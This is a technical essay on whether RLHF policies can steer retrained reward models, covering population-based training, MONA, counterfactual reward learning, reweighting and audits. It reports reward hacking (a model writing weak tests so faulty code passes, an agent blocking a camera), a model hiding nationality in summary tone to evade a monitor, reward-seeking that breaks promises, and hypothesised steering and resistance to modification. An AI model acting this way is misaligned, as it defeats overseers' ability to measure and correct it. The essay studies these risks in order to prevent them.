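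In the other test, a learner predicts two random numbers that both average 0, so the best prediction for each is 0. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other becomes exactly 0 at the next step and is easy to predict. A learner fails the test if it accepts a larger error now to make its later predictions easier.

Ordinary learners almost always passed both tests. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel, regularly replaces the worst-performing 20 per cent with copies of learners from the best 20 per cent, and randomly changes settings such as the learning rate. Each learner still trained only on its immediate reward, and selection depended only on the reward from the step just before it. Even so, large populations often learned to cooperate, especially when selection was frequent.

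Selection on immediate reward can favour an investment in later reward. For example, if one agent in a population of five cooperators switches to defection, it earns 0.5 at first, because its previous move was cooperative, and the method copies it. From then on a defector earns −0.5 while established cooperators earn 0, so selection begins to remove defectors. Selection favours cooperation at this stage because an agent that cooperates now has usually cooperated before. A developer who compares policies by their latest scores relies on a similar correlation if each score comes from a reward model shaped by that policy's earlier outputs.

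Two control experiments separated this mechanism from ordinary long-term planning. When the outer method instead maximised the sum of rewards over an interval, cooperation appeared only if the interval was longer than one step. Krueger and colleagues also tried Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from experience, with no selection between learners and no weight on future rewards. In 10 of 30 runs, the agent still learned to cooperate most of the time. While the agent kept defecting, its estimate for defecting fell towards −0.5, and its estimate for cooperating moved towards 0 while it kept cooperating. Without a particular starting condition, the agent always learned to defect, but the result shows that setting the weight on future rewards to zero does not guarantee short-sighted behaviour.

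Krueger and colleagues' remedy, context swapping, rotates the learners through separate copies of the environment, so that when one learner gives up reward now for more later, another learner gets the later reward. Suppose an honest policy and a steering policy swap reward models after the first round of the earlier example. The steering policy earns 0.9 and then 1.0, for a total of 1.9, and the honest one earns 1.0 and then 1.5, for a total of 2.5. Selection now favours the honest policy, although the steered reward model is as wrong as before. In both of their tests, swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level of ordinary learners. The main exception was a population of ten with selection at every step, where agents still cooperated up to 20 per cent of the time. With Q-learning, no run with swapping produced mostly cooperative behaviour.

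Swapping did not help in a more complex simulation, in which a system recommended articles to ten types of user. Showing an article to one type of user increased that group's interest in similar articles, and users came back more often if they liked what they saw. Population-based training made the system's predictions accurate sooner, but it also changed users' interests and the mix of users faster. Among systems that predicted more than 60 per cent of clicks correctly, those with population-based training caused more change for the same accuracy. Krueger and colleagues think swapping is unsuitable here because the user populations diverge, so the best behaviour for one may be wrong for another. Raters with different standards could cause the same problem in RLHF.

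### Tracing the incentive in a diagram

A causal influence diagram shows where a steering incentive comes from. It has nodes for each decision the policy makes, each reward counted in training, and the variables in between, with arrows for causal effects. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* uses these diagrams to analyse agents that interfere with their own rewards.

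In a causal diagram of two rounds of RLHF, one arrow runs from the first-round output to the first-round reward. A chain of arrows also runs from that output to the raters' choices, then to the next reward model, and then to the second-round reward. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) explain in *MONA* that an agent has an incentive to control something if controlling it directly could increase the agent's reward. The policy has this incentive for the next reward model only if an unbroken chain of arrows runs from the policy's output, through that reward model, to a reward used to train the policy on that output.

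If only the first-round reward counts, no such chain exists, and the policy has no incentive to steer, whatever the size of the rewards. If both rewards count, the chain is complete, but the incentive depends on their size. With a second-round reward of 1.05 instead of 1.5, steering would earn 1.95 in total and honesty would earn more. In both cases the output still affects the raters' choices, so the policy can change the refit by accident. Krueger and colleagues similarly note that removing a learner's incentive to change users' preferences does not give it an incentive to preserve them.

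Dropping all later rewards also removes credit for the legitimate benefits an early output can have later, such as when an assistant asks a question in one round that lets it give a better answer in the next. A path-specific objective gives credit for effects along some causal paths and ignores effects along others. Here, a developer could score the second-round outputs with the reward model that would have resulted if a reference policy had written the first-round outputs. The steering policy would then earn 0.9 in the first round and 1.0 in the second, for a total of 1.9, compared with 2.0 for the honest policy. A useful question would still get credit for the better answer.

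To build that alternative reward model, the developer would have to collect comparisons of the reference policy's outputs and fit a second time. It would also be trained on fewer outputs like the current policy's, which is the weakness refitting was supposed to correct. The calculation is exact only if the developer's diagram is correct. For instance, if the first-round output also changes what the users want, the developer must decide whether the policy should get credit for that effect.

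### A test of short-sighted training

MONA stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. An ordinary agent learns to maximise the sum of its current and future rewards, whereas a MONA agent chooses each action to maximise only

immediate reward + approval,

where approval is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. The agent can therefore learn long plans, but only through steps whose value the overseer can foresee. Farquhar and colleagues prove from the diagram that a MONA agent has no incentive to control later states or later rewards, although it does have one to mislead the overseer about the current step.

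One of their experiments resembles a refit, because the model's first output determines how its second is scored. A version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash writes ten tests for a programming problem and earns a reward if they are correct. It then writes a program and earns a reward if the program passes those tests. With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that were correct but too simple, so faulty programs passed. Its measured reward was high, but its programs did badly on separate, thorough tests. The MONA model was trained with the same reward scheme, except that its first step got no credit for reward earned in the second. It earned a lower measured reward but wrote better programs.

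In another experiment, a model summarised loan applications and then decided on them using only its summaries. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. Farquhar and colleagues had built the data so that the applicant's nationality always predicted the right decision, while their cash flow predicted it only 70 per cent of the time. Ordinary training taught the model to convey nationality through the tone of the summary. For example, when the researchers changed an applicant's nationality from Welsh to English, the model described the same finances more negatively. The model trained with MONA scored about as well as a model can without using nationality.

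Approval stops working as a safeguard if it depends on what happens next. Farquhar and colleagues tried basing it on the decision a frozen model made after reading the policy's summary. The policy learned to influence the frozen model through the tone of its summaries, and decisions again depended on nationality. By the same reasoning, a developer who rewarded outputs for improving the next round's scores would add an incentive to steer later reward models to a loop that lacked one.

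A third experiment measured how much performance an agent loses by being short-sighted. An agent in a small grid world had to push one of two boxes into a hole, under a camera that ended the episode when it detected a box going in. By blocking the camera, the agent could push in both boxes and collect the reward twice. Agents that planned far enough ahead learned to do this, but a fully short-sighted agent with accurate approval did not. But when the approval was noisy, the agent sometimes needed a longer planning horizon to complete the task at all. Some intermediate horizons still gave good performance without cheating, though a developer would have to find them.

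Farquhar and colleagues also expect MONA to lose good strategies that people cannot foresee. Their example is a move by AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, that top players first took for a blunder and later thought brilliant. They do not recommend MONA for current systems, where they think monitoring is a better first step. MONA also does not prevent misbehaviour within a single step, so a flattering answer could still win immediate approval and distort the next refit.

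The usual RLHF round doesn't reward a policy for its effect on later reward models, so developers need no extra measures to avoid a steering incentive. That could change if they refit the reward model while a long task was still running. The rewards for that task would then come from more than one reward model, and a training method that added them up would credit early outputs for changing later scores.

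### When the reward learner looks ahead

Some of the damage from refitting arises because the developer fits a reward model without considering how the policy will respond to it. One can write the developer's task as a bilevel problem, in which one optimisation contains another. The developer chooses the reward model's parameters, φ, to minimise a loss

L(φ, π(φ)),

where π(φ) is the policy that results from training against that reward model. Changing φ affects the loss directly, and also indirectly by changing the policy and with it the comparisons that raters will see. An ordinary refit takes account of only the direct effect.

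In this formulation the developer looks ahead and the policy responds. If the roles are reversed, the policy is chosen to maximise

J(π, φ(π)),

where φ(π) is the reward model that results from a refit on π's outputs. The indirect effect now gives the policy credit for changing its reward model, which is a steering incentive. In the two-round example, switching from honesty to steering has a direct effect of −0.1 and an indirect effect of +0.5. The two formulations look alike, and either could go by the name of bilevel RLHF, so it matters who does the optimising. Population-based training resembles the second, since it selects policies by rewards that the policies themselves have affected.

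Letting the developer look ahead removes the policy's steering incentive only if the inner training still treats the reward model as fixed. It also creates a new problem if the loss measures the wrong thing. Suppose one reward model leads the policy to write pairs on which raters agree 90 per cent of the time, and another leads it to write pairs on which they agree 60 per cent of the time. Even if both reward models predict these rates perfectly, the average prediction loss (the negative logarithm of the probability given to the rater's choice) is 0.33 for the first and 0.67 for the second. A developer who minimised prediction loss over both levels would choose the first because it makes raters easier to predict, whether or not the policy's outputs are better. The recommender in Krueger and colleagues' simulation improved its accuracy in much the same way, by changing its users. A suitable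 loss would have to measure how good the policy's outputs are, which requires some evidence unaffected by the policy.

### Models that respond to what a grader rewards

The steering described so far results from the training updates themselves. A model could also steer because it has learned to pursue reward and works out that its outputs affect later reward models. It is unknown whether any model does this, but there is evidence about whether models learn to pursue reward.

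*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model acts on its beliefs about what its grader, meaning any process that scores its outputs, rewards. Good behaviour alone cannot reveal reward-seeking, because a reward-seeking model and one that does the task regardless of reward act alike whenever the grader rewards the task. The researchers therefore trained two copies of a model on invented documents, giving each copy opposite claims about what the grader rewards, and measured how far their behaviour diverged.

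They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. In one test, the model could complete a coding task only by breaking an explicit promise.

| Version of o3 | Broken promises if the grader rewards completing the task | Broken promises if the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
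| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Across 14 coding tests, later versions also tended to side more with the grader's preferences on style, but they handled conflicts between other authorities, such as users and the company's leadership, much as earlier ones had. In a separate experiment, training OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests raised the average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points.

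The effect may not be general. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to replicate it with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of training, but did not find it. Højmark and colleagues expect more reinforcement learning to encourage reward-seeking, because working out what the grader rewards is useful in many tasks. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar hypothesis from a mathematical toy model, in which sufficiently diverse training makes reward-seeking dominate even if it starts out rare. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a framework for measuring the training pressures that make such traits more common. These tools could eventually reduce the guesswork about which motivations a training run favours.

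The experiments concerned the grader of the task at hand, so whether a reward-seeking model would care about later reward models has to be inferred. The answer depends on what the model seeks. In the two-round example, a model that wants a high score on its current output would choose honesty, which scores 1.0 instead of 0.9, while one that wants the most total reward over all of training would choose steering. Højmark and colleagues also describe models that seek approval as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification. Such a model might prefer a later reward model that leaves its behaviour unchanged, even if its total reward were lower. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* treats reward-seeking as one of several motivations that training could favour about equally, and considers it far from certain that any of them will arise.

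Even a model that wanted later reward would not always find steering worthwhile. With 10,000 outputs per round, a single steering output raises the average later reward by only 0.00005 and lowers its own reward by 0.1. A model that cared about only one later conversation would therefore lose more than it gained. To benefit, it would have to value the total reward of all later outputs, or expect other copies of itself to make the same choice. It would also need to predict how raters would react and how the refit would generalise from their choices.

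Training within each round would normally discourage steering that lowers reward. But in the loop described in the first section, the policy writes one set of responses for raters to compare and later another for the reward model to score. If the policy could tell the two sets apart, it could steer only in the responses for raters, where the current reward model would not penalise it. This is also an inference about what a capable model could do, and none of the experiments above observed it.

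The method of Højmark and colleagues could be adapted to test whether a model responds to its expected influence on later rewards. Two copies of the model would learn the same facts about what the current grader rewards but opposite claims about how today's outputs will affect the next reward model. If the copies then behaved differently, that would show that the model responds to this expected influence.

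## What a version that cannot be rigged requires

Training that ignores later rewards removes a policy's incentive to steer its reward model, but the policy can still change the reward model by accident. Preventing this too requires that refitting the reward model give the same result on average, whatever the policy writes. In theory, any reward learning process has a version with this property. Building one for a real assistant lowers accuracy, requires more data, or both.

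### The reward a default policy would have led to

Armstrong and colleagues return to the example of the agent that can write its own reward on the note in the envelope. Suppose the agent has to maximise the reward that would have been on the note if nobody had switched the agent on. It can still write a note, but that note is no evidence of which reward would have been there if the agent had stayed off.

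The general method is called counterfactual reward learning. It starts from any learning process ρ, however riggable, and a default policy π₀. For each environment μ, the designer works out which reward functions ρ would have produced if π₀ had acted there:

P(R | η, μ) = Σ over h of P(h | π₀, μ) × P(R | h, ρ).

The agent uses its real history only to update its beliefs about which environment it is in, and it averages over environments using those beliefs. This is an uninfluenceable process with one particular choice of the rule η. The agent's policy does not appear in the formula for η, so its actions cannot change which reward function goes with which environment.

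Suppose the default policy in the career example is to ask the mother, and each parent's answer is an independent coin toss. The rule η then assigns the banker reward to the two worlds in which the mother would say "banker". A child who asks the father and hears "doctor" learns nothing about what the mother would say, so each career still has a probability of one half, and the choice of parent no longer determines the career.

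In the grid-world simulations, the second agent worked this way, and its default policy was to walk to the mother. When scored by what the mother would say, it did better than the ordinary agent in three of the four set-ups. For example, when both parents were certain to say "doctor", it went straight to the stethoscope and earned 0.9, while the ordinary agent avoided asking and lost 0.1. In the fourth set-up, the parents were certain to agree and both answers were equally likely, and each agent earned 5.2.

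These comparisons use the default policy to define what is correct. If the default walked to the father, his answer would count instead. If it went straight for the money without asking anyone, the reward would always be an even mixture of banker and doctor, and the agent would take the money whatever either parent thought. That process would be uninfluenceable but would learn nothing, so a useful default policy has to collect good evidence without distorting it.

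An earlier paper, *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (2017), applies the same idea to a single event. The designer makes the reward depend on whether the event would have happened if the agent had always followed a default policy, rather than on whether it actually happens. The paper proves that the agent cannot rig this substitute.

To compute the counterfactual reward, the agent needs to know how the learning process works, how likely each environment is, and what would happen in each one under the default policy. The grid world had only four possible environments. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* points out that an agent can learn to estimate the counterfactual result only if the mechanisms behind it are stable and work the same way under both policies. Even then, the agent may ignore a real correction from its user if the user would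 not have made that correction under the default policy. It may also value information enough to seek it by undesirable means, such as interrogating the user. The paper therefore suggests using the method in an agent that doesn't resist changes to the learning process, so that people can turn the method off.

Armstrong and colleagues add that developers would have to settle a great deal rigorously in advance, including what counts as "asking" and as a "parent". They also describe an algebraic alternative, in which the developer calculates how far an action shifts the average reward function and subtracts that shift. If retraining the reward model on a policy's outputs raises the gap between a detailed and a brief answer from 0.4 points to 1.1, the developer subtracts 0.7. But finding the 0.4 requires retraining on the default policy's outputs, so this saves little work.

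### Rating only what a reference policy writes

With a language model, a developer can run the default policy instead of imagining what it would have done. The developer freezes a reference policy, collects comparisons of its outputs only, and fits the reward model to those. The policy in training contributes nothing to the data, so it cannot change the expected gap D, even if raters make mistakes and the reward model is too simple to represent their preferences.

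The policy can easily regain influence over its reward model. If the developer replaces the reference policy with the latest checkpoint every month, the policy affects the reward model after a month's delay. Raters who also read the trained policy's outputs may carry expectations from them into their comparisons, like the rater who had learned what a silent log meant. And a reward model that starts from the chat model's current weights depends on the policy before it is trained on any comparisons.

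The main drawback is reduced accuracy. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows that a reward model fitted to the starting policy's outputs is generally not the best one for a later policy's outputs, even with unlimited comparisons. Training may therefore never reach the best policy.

Collecting more comparisons from the same reference policy is an inefficient remedy. If the trained policy comes to favour a style that appears in one in 10,000 of the reference policy's responses, 50,000 responses contain about five examples. A broader reference helps more. A developer could build one by combining several frozen models and prompting some of them to flatter the user, evade questions or pad their answers, so that raters judge these habits before the trained policy picks them up. How well this works depends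 on how well the developer can guess the habits in advance.

### The price of reweighting

Developers often already have feedback on the current policy. They could try to make it resemble feedback on the reference policy by giving each rating of an output y the weight

w(y) = π_ref(y) / π(y),

where π_ref(y) and π(y) are the probabilities that the reference policy and the current policy write y. With unlimited data, the weighted fit matches a fit on the reference policy's outputs. This requires that the current policy sometimes writes everything the reference policy does, and that raters judge an output in the same way whichever policy is in use.

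Suppose the reference policy gives plain answers 90 per cent of the time and flattering ones 10 per cent, and the current policy does the reverse. Out of 1,000 ratings of the current policy's answers, 100 are for plain answers and 900 for flattering ones. Each plain answer gets a weight of 0.9/0.1 = 9, and each flattering one a weight of 0.1/0.9 = 1/9. The weighted totals are 900 and 100, which is the right mixture, but 100 ratings now determine most of the result. A standard measure of the loss is the effective sample size:

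(sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights) = 1,000² / (100 × 81 + 900/81) ≈ 123.

If all the ratings are equally noisy, a weighted average of the 1,000 has about as much random error as an ordinary average of 123. A developer who can run the reference policy could get about the same precision by collecting 123 ratings of its answers. Reweighting therefore makes sense mainly for free feedback, such as users' reactions.

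Weighting works less well for comparisons than for single ratings, because the weights of the two responses multiply. A pair of plain answers gets a weight of 81, but only 10 pairs in 1,000 consist of two plain answers, so the effective sample size of 1,000 comparisons falls to about 15.

Weighting whole texts can require even more ratings. If the two policies differ so slightly that each token multiplies the number of ratings needed by only 1.1, the developer needs about 13,800 times as many after 100 tokens. Weighting broad categories, such as plain and flattering, avoids this, but the policy can still move the reward model by changing what it writes within a category.

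Developers can also flatten the weights by raising them to a power below 1. With square roots, the weights in the example become 3 and 1/3, and the effective sample size rises from 123 to 360. But plain answers then make up 50 per cent of the weighted data instead of 90, which leaves much of the policy's influence in place.

Ackermann and colleagues use reweighting in the opposite direction. They weight comparisons of the starting policy's outputs so that the weighted data resembles comparisons of the current policy's outputs, then refit the reward model without collecting new labels. On a summarisation task with a 1-billion-parameter model, ordinary RLHF produced summaries that beat the reference summary 62.9 per cent of the time, according to a larger reward model. Refitting the reward model twice with reweighted comparisons raised this to 73.6 per cent.

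The weights probably account for only part of the improvement. In a separate comparison with one run per method, the full method gained 12 points over ordinary RLHF, but almost 8 of those came from changing the drift penalty to measure distance from a more recent policy. Ackermann and colleagues also flattened the weights by raising them to the power of 0.001, which turns a ratio of a million into a weight of 1.014. This makes sense because their bound on the reward model's error grows in proportion to the largest weight.

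Whether a refit can be rigged depends on the direction of the weighting. Weights that follow the current policy make the reward model more accurate on that policy's outputs, but they also make it depend on the policy by design. Whenever the reward model is imperfect, the policy can rig this kind of refit, even though no rater has seen anything the policy wrote.

### Rater models built on checked answers

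Collecting feedback on a reference policy keeps the target constant, but the target is still what raters think of that policy's outputs, including the raters' mistakes. Correcting those mistakes requires a rater model with the right error rates. In the flattery example, a learner using the raters' true error rates had an expected gap of 0 whichever way the policy wrote.

A developer could get such rates by adding praise to a random half of the answers, so that the two halves are equally good on average. If raters approve of 60 per cent of the answers without praise and 72 per cent of those with it, praise raises the log-odds of approval by 0.54, and the developer can subtract that amount. If the policy chose when to praise, the same comparison would mix the effect of praise with differences in the quality of the answers.

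Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, argue that preference data support such causal conclusions only if no hidden factor affects both which responses people see and how they judge them, and every combination of the features that matter has some chance of occurring. Ordinary chat data can violate both conditions. Medical experts ask about niche topics, receive answers full of jargon and also like such answers more than other people do, so a reward model may wrongly learn that jargon pleases everyone. If work-related questions always receive a formal answer, the data can't separate the effect of the topic from that of the tone. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar recommend targeted interventions during data collection instead of relying on whatever users produce.

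Another source is an audit, in which experts with more time and better tools check a random sample of the comparisons. The developer then calculates how often ordinary raters were wrong about each kind of output. Estimating a 60 per cent rate to within 5 percentage points either way, with 95 per cent confidence, takes about 370 checked comparisons for each kind of output and each type of error.

Audit results also go out of date. Suppose an audit correctly finds that raters pick the flattering answer, A, 90 per cent of the time when it is better than B and 60 per cent when it is worse. The policy then learns to flatter more skilfully, and raters now pick A 80 per cent of the time when it is worse. If a learner starts with a belief in A of 0.5 and still uses the audited rates, its expected belief after one comparison is 0.54, not far from the correct 0.5. But if B is better and ten raters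 compare the two, they will typically vote eight to two for A, and the learner will assign a 62 per cent probability to A being better. The developer would have to repeat the audit for each new policy.

A design that models raters depends on the accuracy of that model. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* explains that the agent cannot learn from its data how feedback relates to the user's true preferences, because it never observes those preferences. The designer therefore has to specify the relationship. The common assumption that people choose roughly in line with their goals does not hold for feedback that the agent has corrupted. An audit provides some of the missing observations, but only for questions that somebody can answer reliably.

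Some researchers have tried changing the raters to fit the model instead. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) reports experiments that train people, or change the question they answer, so that their choices follow the formula the learner assumes. This could reduce ordinary mismatches between their choices and the formula, but it would not help a rater who applies the right formula to an output that hides its faults.

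### What each set-up would give up

In iterated RLHF, the policy determines which pairs of responses the raters compare. Using only a reference policy's outputs removes this influence, but the reward model then gets no comparisons of the current policy's outputs. A less drastic option is to use two reward models. The policy trains against one whose data includes those newer comparisons, and the developer fits the other only to reference outputs to measure how far the first has moved. The policy could still rig the model it trains against, but the developer would see a large shift and could audit the responses on which the two models disagree most.

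Replacing the reward model with a preference model, as Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) do in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, would remove part of the problem. A preference model takes two responses and predicts which of them people prefer. If it is flexible enough and has enough data, its prediction for a pair does not depend on how often that pair occurs. The policy then trains towards a Nash equilibrium, which here means a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. This approach still requires examples of every relevant kind of pair, and the preference model would learn misled raters' choices as accurately as a reward model does.

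When the feedback comes from users, the policy also affects who reacts and their habits. Correcting for response rates removes part of this effect. A more thorough design gives a randomly chosen group of new users a frozen reference assistant from their first day and trains the reward model only on their reactions. Those users would have to keep using an older assistant, and they would provide little data. At the rate of hearts in Meta's study, a group that accounts for 1 per cent of a million messages would leave about ten hearts.

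A policy could change which response ordinary RLHF selects by driving away a few users of one type. In an example from Munos and colleagues, three types of people, each about a third of the population, disagree about three responses. If one type is slightly rarer than the others, RLHF selects the first response every time, and if it is slightly more common, RLHF selects the second every time. The Nash equilibrium uses all three responses in nearly equal shares and changes only gradually with the population.

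When people's preferences change, a developer needs a reference point for the raters as well as for the outputs. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) suggests that people who watch an agent learn reward it for trying at first and later expect results. On its longer tasks, people rated similar behaviour inconsistently, which fits this explanation but could also be noise. If standards do drift this way, a developer can use new raters each round or show the same raters a random mix of early and late outputs.

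Neither option is available for an assistant that serves one person for years. Keeping that person's initial preferences can lock in bad ones, as Carroll, Foote and colleagues show with an example in which the user, Bob, is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences.

A counterfactual target would be what Bob would have come to want if he had used a reference assistant instead. This target leaves room for people to change, but nobody can observe both versions of Bob, so the developer has to predict one of them from data on other users. The recommender simulations included a target of this kind, and their predictor made its largest errors about the recommender that had changed its users most. The target would also ignore any change of mind that only the new assistant could have caused, including a welcome one. To choose the reference assistant, the developer has to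 decide which influences on a person are acceptable.

When a policy labels its own outputs, the judge's weights must be separated from the policy's. Freezing the judge does this but keeps its original errors, and any reward model fitted to its choices must also use outputs from a reference policy. Adding data from the policy does not always improve a reward model. *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (2025) updates a reward model with responses that the policy wrote before and after a round of training. When the reward model learned only from such responses, its performance fell slightly. Problems with answers from an outside source would let the judge improve without depending on the policy, but developers usually turn to self-labelling because they lack such answers.

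### Comparing refits

Developers who keep a riggable loop can at least measure how much the policy moves the reward model. The definition of D suggests a direct test:

1. Starting from one checkpoint, train several policies to write differently, for example one that favours long answers, one that flatters and one that does neither.
2. Have each policy answer the same prompts, and assign raters to policies at random. Collect several separate batches of comparisons for each policy.
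3. Refit the reward model on each batch, always from the same starting weights but with a new random seed.
4. Score one fixed set of response pairs with every reward model, and record the gap in score within each pair.

If the refit is unriggable, reward models from different policies should differ on average no more than they would by chance. The separate batches matter because changing only the seed shows just the randomness in the fitting procedure, while D also averages over chance in the responses and in the raters' choices. The fixed set should include typical outputs of each policy and some that none of them would write.

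Random variation between refits may be large. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) trained ten reward models on the same data, with a shared, frozen language model and separate scoring layers. On four benchmark datasets, the variance of the scores they gave the same response averaged more than 4, a standard deviation of about 2 points, and the models differed by more than constant offsets. If gaps vary that much between refits, a true difference of 0.7 points on a single pair would reach two standard errors only after about 65 refits for each policy. Averaging over many pairs that differ in the same trait would reduce this number if their errors are largely independent.

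Ordinary validation data can hide the variation between seeds. In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues trained 25 reward models for each task and model size, with five fine-tuning runs from each of five pretraining runs. On held-out summaries like those in the training data, the accuracy of the smallest models had a standard deviation of only 0.3 percentage points. But two reward models from different pretraining runs disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 responses was best, and they agreed less about the outputs of policies that had been through RLHF. A developer should therefore use the same fixed pairs to measure both the variation between seeds and the variation between policies. Eisenstein and colleagues also found that reward models from the same pretraining run share errors, so a test that uses a single run is weak evidence about reward models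 built on another.

The measure used to compare reward models also matters. Wolf and colleagues rescale the scores of two reward models and calculate the maximum mean discrepancy, a measure of the difference between two distributions. This suits their purpose of detecting trouble among the highest scores. But if two reward models differ only in swapping the scores of a plain and a flattering answer, their scores have the same distribution, so this measure would not detect the swap. Rescaling also removes changes in the size of the gaps between scores, which affect how far a policy moves against a penalty for drifting.

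Two controls would help explain a positive result. In the first, one frozen judge would relabel every batch. If the difference between policies remained, it would come from which outputs the policies wrote, and if it disappeared, it would have come from the raters. In the second, every refit would use the reference policy's outputs, so any remaining difference would point to a flaw in the test. A negative result is harder to interpret because it covers only the policies tested, and further training might produce a policy that moves the reward model in another way.

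*RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, includes a comparison of this kind, made for a different purpose. Its developers had reward models rank the responses of eight language models to 977 prompts. Reward models trained on preference data that included responses from Tulu, a family of open models, ranked Tulu's responses higher than reward models trained on another dataset, Skywork, did. One would expect this if the policy behind the data affected the result. But the datasets also differed in other ways. The Tulu data had 270,000 comparisons labelled by GPT-4o, while the Skywork data had 80,000 drawn from existing collections. Reward models also favoured the responses of the language model they were built from, whichever data they were trained on, which supports the advice to use the same starting weights in every refit.

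Ackermann and colleagues isolated the effect of the outputs in a small artificial task, where a policy chose points on a plane and the reward model had one hidden layer of four units. The first reward model was accurate for the starting policy and became less accurate as the policy moved. Refitting it on the same labels and changing only how much each point counted made it more accurate for the later policy.

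The experiment by Hahm and colleagues with the word "AI" comes closest for language models, because the AI rater stayed the same while the policy's habits varied. It is good evidence that a policy can shift a retrained reward model without misleading anyone, but the researchers planted the habit. None of these studies measured how much the policies that developers actually train shift their reward models, compared with the variation between random seeds.
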